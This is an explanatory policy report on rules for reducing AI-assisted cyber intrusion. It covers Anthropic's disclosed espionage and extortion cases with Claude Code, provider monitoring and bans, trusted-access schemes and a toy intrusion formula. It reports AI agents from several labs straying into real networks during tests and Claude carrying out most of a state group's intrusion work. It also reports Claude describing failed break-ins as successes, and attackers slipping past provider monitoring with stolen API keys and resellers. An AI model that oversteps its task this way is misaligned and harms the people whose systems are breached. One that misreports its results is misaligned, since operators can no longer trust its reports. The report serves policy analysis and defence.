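# Which Regulatory Interventions Reduce AI-Enabled Cyber Intrusion

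## How an AI-assisted intrusion unfolds and where rules can act

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system and whatever the intruder then does inside it. Criminals and government hackers broke into networks for decades without artificial intelligence, and most of their methods are still the same in 2026. But AI models now do part of the work, and some do most of it when people run them as agents, which plan and take a series of actions with software tools.

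Governments can act at several intervention points between a model's development and its use against a victim. They can require tests of a model before its release, limit who may use it, order companies to report incidents, regulate how researchers disclose software flaws, and impose security duties on operators of critical infrastructure (services such as power, water, health care and banking whose failure would harm the public). By late 2026 there were real cases to learn from. Spies had run a campaign through a commercial model, the US government had used export controls to take two models off the market, and attackers had used security-testing software against organisations in several sectors. Whether a rule reduces intrusions depends on which step of an attack it affects and how easily the attacker can get round it.

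### Four stages at one hospital

A hypothetical regional hospital has 300 beds, a small IT department and an ageing web portal that lets staff read patient records from home. Three weeks ago, the portal's maker published a fix for a serious vulnerability, a flaw that an intruder can use, but the hospital has not installed it because doing so would take the portal offline for a night. A criminal group seeking money goes through four stages: it finds targets, gains entry, spreads inside the network, and steals or damages something.

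While it is finding targets, the group wants a list of organisations with weak systems and enough money to pay, not this hospital in particular. Ordinary search tools already let people with little skill build such a list, so AI changes the skill requirement only slightly. It has a larger effect on scale. An agent can sort through thousands of organisations and profile each one for the price of running the model, so the list can now include a hospital once too small to justify a skilled person's time. Richard Horne heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps defend British networks. In a June 2026 lecture at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, he said that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of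 Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

For entry, the group might use the flaw in the portal, log in with a stolen password or trick an employee. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) reports agency figures showing that, in the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing (deceptive messages), the misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service. AI lowers the skill needed for entry, since a person who cannot program can ask a model for code. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and that 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware.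 These figures describe the people Anthropic caught, who may be less careful than the ones it missed. The hospital's three weeks would have been risky even in May 2025, when the NCSC judged that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use in attacks had shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

The first machine the group enters holds little of value. To make money, the group has to learn how the network fits together, take over accounts with wider powers, and reach the patient records and backups. Spreading inside a network used to be slow and require scarce skill, because a person had to sit at a keyboard for days and choose a new step after each failure. An agent can work through the night, and one person can run agents in several networks at once. Models are also getting better at spreading inside networks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*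 reports that two models solved the hardest simulated network the testers had built in a UK government test, the results of which were published on 1 December 2026.

The group then copies the records, locks the hospital's files and demands payment, a scheme known as ransomware. AI helps more with the theft than with the damage. In January 2024 the NCSC expected attackers to use AI to pick out high-value data quickly, a task that once took days of reading through stolen files. Attackers had automated file locking long before then, and some damage takes hardly any skill. In October 2026 intruders turned up the temperature in French supermarkets' refrigerators, and food thawed. Horne said that AI had played no part and that the units were obsolete, connected directly to the internet and still using their default passwords, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure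 by 2028, official says* (2026).

The hospital's IT staff have AI too, but they cannot give it the same freedom. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises a blog post by David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, that explains why. Automated systems work well when success is clear, and an attacker's tool can tell whether a break-in worked. Defenders often have no clear point at which they have succeeded. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a mistaken defensive action disrupts the live system. If an automated defender at the hospital wrongly cuts off the portal or the laboratory system, doctors lose access just as they would in an attack. A person therefore has to approve each step, which takes time. Chismon advised starting with low-risk uses, such as summaries of threat reports, while continuing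 to improve security by traditional means.

### Adviser, directed agent, agent without orders to attack

How much of the hospital intrusion AI speeds up depends on the model's role. When the model is an adviser, the intruder asks it what an error message means or how to write a piece of code, but still types every command, and the attack stops when they run out of patience or understanding. When the model is a directed agent, the intruder gives it a goal and it carries out the steps, while the intruder checks in occasionally and decides what to do with the results. One person can then attack many hospitals, limited by their computing budget and their attention.

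An agent can also enter the hospital's network without being told to attack anyone. For example, a developer gives it a legitimate task, such as a hacking exercise on a simulated network, and the agent strays onto a real network while working on it.

A provider's safeguards, which make a model refuse harmful requests or block them, work better for some of these roles than for others. An adviser receives one question at a time, and many such questions look the same whether they come from an intruder or from the hospital's own IT staff. A directed agent leaves a longer trail, so a provider that monitors its servers has more evidence to examine. When an agent strays, there is no malicious customer to ban or malicious request to refuse, so the remedy must come from how the developer sets up and isolates the exercise.

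In May 2025 the NCSC thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. The December 2026 test is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that forecast, although it used a simulated network rather than a real one such as a working hospital's. The forecast never gave much reassurance about ordinary attacks on known weaknesses, which don't have to be advanced to succeed.

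### Four pathways

The same hospital can fall victim by four pathways, which differ in who controls the model and therefore in who could stop it.

The intruder may misuse a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers. The provider can see the requests, refuse them, close the account and tell the authorities. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for this kind of misuse, and according to Mishcon de Reya the people behind them used AI at every stage from reconnaissance to final impact. A ban can therefore interrupt an intrusion at any stage if the provider notices in time and the intruder cannot get AI help elsewhere.

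Attackers blocked by one provider can often get access to a model another way. An attack framework, which is software that connects a model to hacking tools and directs it through an intrusion, can run on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use beyond the developer's control. It can also run on resold access, where a middleman opens accounts with a provider and sells their use to people the provider would turn away. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed much of the fall in attackers' costs in autumn 2026 to frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegal resellers. Resold access is easier to cut off than open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they have been downloaded. A provider that detects a reseller can close its accounts, though the reseller may open more.

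In a third pathway, attackers exploit newly found flaws. Both attackers and defenders can use AI to find vulnerabilities, and New Zealand's NCSC's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* warns that malicious users will exploit them faster and at greater scale than before. A vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it is called a zero-day. If a well-meaning researcher finds it first, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the software's maker privately and publishes once a fix is available or a deadline passes. Publication also informs attackers, so the hospital must then protect itself before they exploit the flaw. In late October 2026, governments and companies hurried to install updates after AI-assisted work uncovered two critical flaws in a programming language that ABC News described as vital to 70% of the world's websites. In theory, the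 flaws let an outsider take control of a web server without a password.

In the last pathway, an AI agent strays into real systems while being tested. According to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did this during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most of them got in by basic means, including reusing exposed credentials. Such an agent or a criminal could get into a hospital that left a working password in a public place.

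Real cases can combine pathways. A group could ask a hosted model to explain a newly published flaw, then use a framework running on an open-weight model to carry out the attack. The hosted model's provider would see only the request for an explanation, which looks harmless.

### How attackers use AI now, and the outlook to 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a formal assessment issued in November 2026, projects these trends to 2028. The agency's assessment staff combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources. Its separate Annual Review, dated 3 November, also makes forecasts to 2028. NCSC analysts use a fixed scale of probability on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90% and "almost certain" means 95% or more.

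According to the NCSC's Annual Review, it is highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their operations. Its chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), says AI is changing the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, while attackers' goals remain much the same. The agency also thought AI was more likely to scale up existing tactics than to find entirely new vulnerabilities, ABC News reported. Horne expected an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. He attributed this to "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" rather than any new form of attack, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

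On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents. According to Martin's November report, the NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing he could not already get.

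These statements deserve weight because the agency handles the incidents itself, but they do not measure AI's effect. Constantin reports that in the year to August 2026 the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, gave support in 337 and rated 80 as nationally significant. Reports can rise because attacks rise or because more victims notice and come forward. Part of the evidence is secret. The agency also has a reason to stress both the danger and the value of basic security measures, since its job includes persuading company boards to spend money on security.

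If the NCSC is right about known weaknesses, security duties could have stopped many of that autumn's intrusions, whichever model the attackers used. The case for limiting access to models depends much more on who is attacking. Horne traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on British critical infrastructure, including hospitals, to hostile states, and the NCSC managed 200 incidents affecting that infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May 2026, according to Computer Weekly. Losing an account with a provider would hinder a petty criminal on a monthly subscription far more than a state, which can pay for its own computers and run its own models.

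### Where the rules act

Some rules directly block part of an intrusion. An access limit keeps the group from using a capable model or cuts off its access partway through the intrusion. The limit may be a ban, an identity check, an export control, or trusted access, in which a provider gives vetted users abilities that it withholds from the public. A security duty requires the hospital to fix the vulnerability or contain the intruder. Other rules produce information, such as test results, incident reports, and published safety policies, which can stop an intruder only once somebody acts on it.

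| Rule | Where it acts in the hospital case | Kind | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits on models | Before the search for targets, or at any later stage if the provider spots the group | Direct | The group must lack a substitute |
| Security duties on the hospital | At entry (the missing fix), during the spread (limits on powerful accounts), after damage (working backups) | Direct | Someone must check that the hospital complies |
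| Isolation duties on developers | Before a test agent can reach the hospital | Direct | The isolation must hold in practice |
| Testing before release | Before the group can get the model | Information | The developer or a government must restrict the model, or defenders must use the warning |
| Disclosure rules for flaws | Between the discovery of the portal flaw and the group's entry | Information | The maker must write a fix and the hospital must install it |
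| Incident reporting | After the hospital notices the intruder | Information | The authorities must warn others, who must then close the same hole |
| Transparency about safety practices | Before release and while the model is in use | Information | Regulators, customers or courts must press for changes |

Suppose the hospital reports the break-in on a Monday. If the NCSC warns every other user of the portal on Tuesday and they install the fix that night, the report may prevent a dozen intrusions. If the report sits unread in an inbox, the hospital has spent staff time on a form during an emergency without preventing any. Following up takes a lot of work. During the refrigeration attacks, NCSC staff worked through the night to contact organisations with the vulnerable equipment, Horne told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News. The agency's Early Warning service alerted 8,500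 organisations to signs of a suspected compromise in the year to August 2026, Constantin reported. Judging how useful those alerts were would require knowing how many of the organisations acted in time.

Test results need the same kind of follow-up. After the December 2026 test, the NCSC published Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies. For the invented hospital, that means taking the portal off the open internet or going without it for the night while the fix is installed. The advice leaves that choice to the hospital, whereas a security duty would penalize the wrong choice.

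### A simple count

A small formula helps to compare access limits with security duties. Every number in it is invented.

successful intrusions = N × p × [1 − h × b × (1 − s)] × (1 − c × d)

N is the number of attempts, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds when no rule applies. The square bracket covers access limits. In it, h is the share of attempts that rely on hosted models, b is the share of those that providers block, and s is the share of blocked attackers who switch to another tool and carry on, which is called displacement. Access limits therefore remove a fraction h × b × (1 − s) of attempts. The round bracket at the end covers security duties, where c is the share of targets under a duty and d is the cut in successful intrusions at those targets.

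Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, for a baseline of 50 intrusions. If 40% of attempts rely on hosted models, providers block half of those, and half of the blocked attackers switch to other tools, access limits prevent 10% of intrusions and leave 45. If 90% rely on hosted models and only 10% of the blocked attackers switch, about 30 remain. Security duties alone, if they cover half of all targets and halve successful intrusions there, leave 37.5. Access limits therefore prevent fewer intrusions than security duties in the first case and more in the second, even though providers block the same share of hosted-model attempts in both.

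In general, access limits prevent more intrusions than these duties when h × b × (1 − s) is larger than c × d. If 40% of attempts rely on hosted models (h = 0.4) and half of those are blocked (b = 0.5), access limits leave 40 intrusions even if nobody switches (s = 0), which is more than the duties leave. But if the law reaches large hospitals and not clinics and suppliers, so that c falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the duties leave 45 intrusions, no better than the weaker version of access limits.

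Combining the weaker access limits with the original duties reduces intrusions from 50 to about 34. If cheap agents triple the number of attempts and nothing else changes, the same pair of rules leaves about 101 intrusions, twice the old baseline. A regulator who saw that increase would be wrong to conclude that the rules had failed, because there would have been 150 intrusions without them.

Testing, reporting and transparency have no term of their own, so they reduce intrusions only by changing one of the other terms. Suppose a test reveals a model's hacking ability, and the provider responds by raising the share of malicious attempts it blocks, b, from 0.5 to 0.8. In the scenario with heavy reliance and little switching, intrusions fall from about 30 to about 18. If the provider doesn't act on the result, b stays at 0.5 and intrusions stay at about 30. A good disclosure rule would lower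 p once hospitals install the fixes.

The formula counts a hospital locked out of its systems and a defaced website as one intrusion each. It excludes test agents that stray, because they make no deliberate attempts. It also treats its two brackets as independent. They probably aren't, because the states that can run their own models may also be the attackers that target critical infrastructure, where most of the duties apply. Finally, it assumes that attackers who meet resistance change only their tools, when they may also change targets. If a group finds a hospital well defended and attacks a nearby clinic instead, d overstates what the duty achieved.

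## An espionage campaign run through a commercial model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run software, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) made the campaign public on 13 November and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude is a hosted model, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access, but only once it understood what was happening.

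The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and named no victims. Some press coverage confused the organisations targeted with those breached; CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for instance, describes all 30 as breached.

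### The division of labour

People chose the targets and built the attack framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the framework was the hardest part of the operation and took the most human effort. An operator then entered a target, and the framework gave Claude the work in pieces. Claude surveyed the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities and reported back, and a person decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened. A person approved using them to move further into the network, and later decided which of the data Claude had found to take. According to Anthropic's shorter online summary, people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

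In one example from the full report, Claude took one to four hours to find and use a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on decisions. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. From the pace and volume of requests, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Klein thought the same job would have needed about ten people without Claude.

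Anthropic did not publish how it calculated the percentage, which depends heavily on what counts as work. At the midpoints of the ranges in the two examples, the operator supplied 4 or 5% of the working time, which would put Claude's share above 90%. Counting the time people spent building the framework would lower Claude's share, perhaps by a lot.

Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results before relying on them. Anthropic first wrote in its online summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

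A few months earlier, a lone criminal had used the same tool for extortion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes intrusions that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal copied the victims' files without locking them and threatened to publish them, usually demanding between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Claude helped set the ransoms by analysing the victims' stolen financial records. The criminal directed this work much more closely than the espionage group did, yet may have hit more organisations, which suggests that a model can do serious harm without working alone for hours.

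### What Anthropic saw, and when

No provider has enough staff to read every conversation, so detection starts with software. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that score activity for signs of hacking, and YARA rules, which describe patterns associated with malicious code. A flag doesn't prove misuse, because professional security testers send many of the same requests, so an investigator then examines the account's history and searches for other accounts that belong to the same people. If the use is malicious, the provider can ban the accounts, warn the targets it can identify, tell the authorities and share technical traces of the attacker with other companies.

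On 17 December 2025, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told two congressional subcommittees how the company had detected and investigated the campaign in September. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), an automated system raised the alarm within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm. Staff spent the next ten days tracing the campaign and banned accounts as they found them. Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the group had gone to great lengths to hide its origin and purpose, and that its separate activities looked harmless until investigators put them together.

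Up to 24 days may therefore have passed between the first confirmed attack and the last ban. By then the group had stolen passwords and private data from its victims and created ways to get back into their systems. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. The bans stopped the group from using Claude but left any access to the victims' systems in place, and only the victims could remove it.

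The ban may have protected organisations that the group had not yet entered. But Anthropic's report does not distinguish the targets that the ban saved from those that would have held out anyway, and it does not cover what the group did after losing its accounts. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report how many intrusions the ban prevented, or whether the group carried on with another model.

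In the extortion case, the criminal had already taken the data and sent ransom demands by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for that kind of activity and shared technical traces with partners. Within weeks of the August report, the espionage group was using the same product, and Anthropic again responded with better classifiers. A provider can learn from each case, but by then the victims of that case have already been harmed.

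### Doubts about the evidence

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the November report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same intruder has entered their systems. He also said the group's techniques were all off-the-shelf and detectable by existing security products. Klein replied to CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. That would have helped those organisations, but a chemical manufacturer with no such agreement would not have had the indicators to check its own systems unless Anthropic had contacted it directly.

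Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but said the disclosure omitted what defenders most needed to know: which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in, and how reliable the model's output had been.

Academics were divided over the claim of autonomy. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said that ordinary scripts and existing frameworks could achieve similar efficiency, and that it was still hard to link the phases of a complex attack without human checks. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the story plausible but probably overstated. He found the details about the model's errors and low success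 rate convincing, and a company seeking publicity would have little reason to invent them. Other researchers suspected that the claims were marketing, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

Anthropic has an interest in the story. Its report recommends AI for cyber defence, which the company sells, and Graham used the case before Congress to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. But the critics mostly disputed how independent the model was and how much Anthropic had published, and Klein himself said the operation was not fully automatic. The exact percentage also matters less now, because models have since solved the hardest simulated network in the UK government's tests, so the difficulty Mitrokotsa described has shrunk.

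The lack of outside confirmation is a more lasting weakness. In its 26 November letter asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) drew its account of the campaign from the company's own report and press coverage. Graham attributed the campaign to China because of the network the group used to hide itself, its targets and its working hours, which followed the Chinese workday, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose.

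Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could run a private one. She suggested that they wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington. Graham instead told Congress that American models were the best available and that limits on chip exports had kept China from matching them, so the group had to use a service where Anthropic could see its activity.

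Bans and access limits can hamper even a state if Graham was right, at least while the best models are hosted. But if Saade was right, the group could have switched to its own model whenever it wanted, so the ban did little to hinder it. One campaign isn't enough evidence to decide between them, and Graham's argument weakens as open-weight models catch up.

### What the law required, and what a duty would have changed

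Almost everything Anthropic did about the campaign was voluntary. No US federal law required an AI provider to watch its customers for signs of hacking, keep records that would let others reconstruct an attack, or warn the victims. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that most management of AI risks was still voluntary in February 2026. A few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law, such as incident reporting.

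The closest federal law was the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about threats but does not require them to share anything. At the time of the December hearing, it was due to expire on 30 January 2026, and Representative Shri Thanedar wanted Congress to extend it for ten years. Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see when attackers misused AI tools. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. He asked Congress for government testing of models, better channels for sharing intelligence and more help for defenders. None of these measures would require providers to monitor their customers or warn victims.

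A duty to monitor would probably have changed little in this case, because Anthropic was already monitoring. The two-week delay came from the difficulty of recognising the attack, which a legal duty would not have reduced. Such a duty would matter more for providers that do little monitoring, since an attacker can choose the provider that monitors least. It would also lead providers to suspect more innocent customers, especially security testers, and close accounts they need for their work.

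An outside body could have answered Easterly's questions if the law had required Anthropic to keep records and let that body inspect them. Anthropic evidently had enough records to reconstruct the campaign in detail. With access to them, a regulator could have recalculated the 80 to 90% figure, counted the human interventions and compared the times of the first suspicious request and the first flag. The logs of an intrusion also contain passwords and private data stolen from the victims, so the law would have to specify who may hold the logs and for how long.

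A duty to warn victims would probably have had the largest effect. Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" during its ten-day investigation, which left the company to decide whom to tell and when. Each of those days mattered to an organisation with an intruder inside its network. A legal deadline of, say, three days after a provider identifies a likely victim would have made Anthropic send the first warnings before the investigation was complete.

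Claude's errors would make such a deadline harder to meet. A provider learns of a break-in partly from the model's output, which in this campaign sometimes described successes that had not happened, so investigators had to confirm which intrusions were real. Under a short deadline, some organisations would receive warnings about break-ins that never happened and spend a day or two investigating them. That seems better than leaving a spy with a working password, although too many false alarms would teach people to ignore them. A law could reduce the problem by letting providers send a provisional warning and confirm or withdraw it later.

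### Growth since 2025

By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting far more of this activity. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that the November campaign's methods had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Publicly available attack frameworks now provide much of what the Chinese group had to build itself. In most of the hacking cases, people still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and no operation depended on an entirely new technique.

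The attackers had become more varied. One suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly 50 organisations included two undergraduates. A single French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics. Some criminals began stealing data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. A provider that takes two weeks to notice an attack that fast can only help protect later victims.

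Several attackers also used stolen API keys, the codes that let a paying customer's software connect to a model. One group used a victim's key to run attacks for about three weeks, and the activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. This activity looks to the provider like that of a legitimate customer with a real name and a payment history. Cancelling a stolen key stops the attacker from using it, but it also cuts off the customer's software, and the attacker may have more keys.

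Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which carry extra safeguards. That is only weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the public could not use Fable for most of the period.

Other companies have reported some evidence of the same trend. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the December hearing that state-backed hackers had until recently used AI mainly for research, troubleshooting and writing. Over the previous year, he said, Google had found malware that used language models during live operations, for instance to rewrite its own code and avoid detection. He said this was still at an early stage. In July 2026 Microsoft described one method used by the Russian group in Anthropic's report, so two companies had seen parts of the same operation. Anthropic's September report also included technical traces of several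 groups, the kind of evidence that Beaumont had found missing a year earlier.

These published cases don't measure how common such misuse is. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, and it warned that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel ones. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also choose which cases to publish. A rise in published cases can come from more attackers, better detection or a larger investigations team.

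Counts of banned accounts have similar problems. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned are only the ones its automated safeguards and investigators caught. The count is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, since the espionage group alone used many accounts. A provider's bans could double because it caught a larger share of attackers or because there were more attackers.

Investigators could estimate the missing number by comparing two independent lists. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider detects 40 intrusions that used its model in a year. Incident investigators, working from the victims' side, find 50 that used the same model, and 10 of those are also on the provider's list. The provider has caught a fifth of the intrusions the investigators found. If it caught the same fraction of all intrusions that used its model, there were about 200. The true number would be higher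 if careless attackers are easier for both sides to find, which seems likely. Victims usually cannot tell which model an attacker used, so the investigators would need to match incident reports against providers' logs.

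## Releasing a model only to vetted defenders

Anthropic's bans in the espionage case came after the break-ins, but a provider can also act earlier by limiting who gets a capable model. Trusted access schemes are meant to let vetted defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Anthropic and OpenAI set up such schemes in early 2026 and wrote their own rules for them.

### Project Glasswing

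On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program with new GPT 5.4 Cyber* reported that experts in the US and UK also saw a significant advance but still debated how much it would change security in practice.

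At launch, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic chose who got access, though maintainers of open-source software could apply. Participants could use the model to search their own code for flaws and stage mock attacks on their own systems. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million of free use for them.

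The launch announcement explained what members could do with the model but not how Anthropic would monitor them. The members were some 50 established organisations, so contracts and reputation probably provided much of the assurance that formal checks provide in a larger scheme.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet security standards before it got access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

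The scheme's membership had grown from about 50 to about 200 in eight weeks. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so the scheme reached roughly one in a thousand of them.

On 6 October Anthropic opened a larger scheme with an application process and moved the Glasswing members into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number, and a description of their security work. Firms that want to use the model for mock attacks need further proof, such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for a flaw they found. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for the top tier.

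The program also checks how well applicants protect their accounts, since a stolen account would give a criminal the same access as its owner. Members must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December the lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. One of the groups in Anthropic's September misuse report used a victim's key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have ended that sooner, although the group might have stolen the next key too.

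Anthropic watches for misuse by keeping records of how members use the program and having staff review activity that automated systems flag. Some organisations are exempt from the record-keeping, so Anthropic has less evidence to examine if one of their accounts is misused.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started a different kind of scheme two months before Anthropic, on 5 February. The public could already use OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and the scheme relaxed some safeguards for users who verified their identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also offered more permissive models to a few security teams by invitation. Classifiers continued to monitor for suspicious activity.

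In April OpenAI began expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with extra tiers for people who accepted closer checks. The highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a general model that refused less security work and could analyse compiled software without its source code. The scheme relied on "know your customer" checks, the kind banks run on new clients. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warned that the company might limit access to permissive models where it keeps no records or where customers come through another company's platform, because it sees less of who is using the model and why.

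Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 member organisations, mostly banks and technology firms. Five of them had been launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI also gave access to two government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

By May, a verified defender could get help analysing malware or checking that a fix worked, while safeguards still blocked help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reserved a more permissive model for authorised mock attacks. From 1 June, it also required stronger login protection for individuals using the most permissive models.

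In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme, now part of its Daybreak programme, into two tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often its models carried out requests for advanced offensive work. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to Red members, completed 95.0%.

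Those figures come from OpenAI's own set of unusually sensitive requests, so they are weak evidence about everyday defence, which Blue is meant to help with. But they do show that a criminal who took over a Blue account would gain almost nothing on this kind of work, while a Red account would remove nearly every refusal. The strictest checks therefore belong on Red, and OpenAI has been tightening access to it. In August it offered both tiers to approved individuals, but by the end of November it no longer took individual applications for Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced on 5 November, introduced a still more capable model, which Red members need separate approval to use.

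OpenAI uses automated monitoring on members and limits each approval to stated uses. Members may not resell their access or build it into products for their own customers. They also sign statements that their work is authorised. OpenAI often has to trust these statements because a provider cannot easily tell who owns the system being tested.

By late 2026 the two schemes looked much alike:

| Tier | Who may apply | What it adds |
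|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised mock attacks and the tools for them |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised mock attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
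| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individual adults | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and models trained for security work |

### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version for general use, shortly before the export-control order that temporarily withdrew it. The system passed certain high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests from Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model that was already public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* gave no error rate for this filter. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would also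 go to the weaker model.

This arrangement limits the harm when the filter diverts a legitimate request by mistake. A hospital's security officer, for example, still gets an answer, though from a less capable model. A diverted attacker gets only what Opus 4.8 already offered everyone. But if the filter misses a harmful request, the attacker gets the full ability of Fable 5.

A week before the release, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a public model of this class, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. A conservative filter gives up some precision to gain strength, which may explain how the company could release the model so soon.

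### How much time restriction buys

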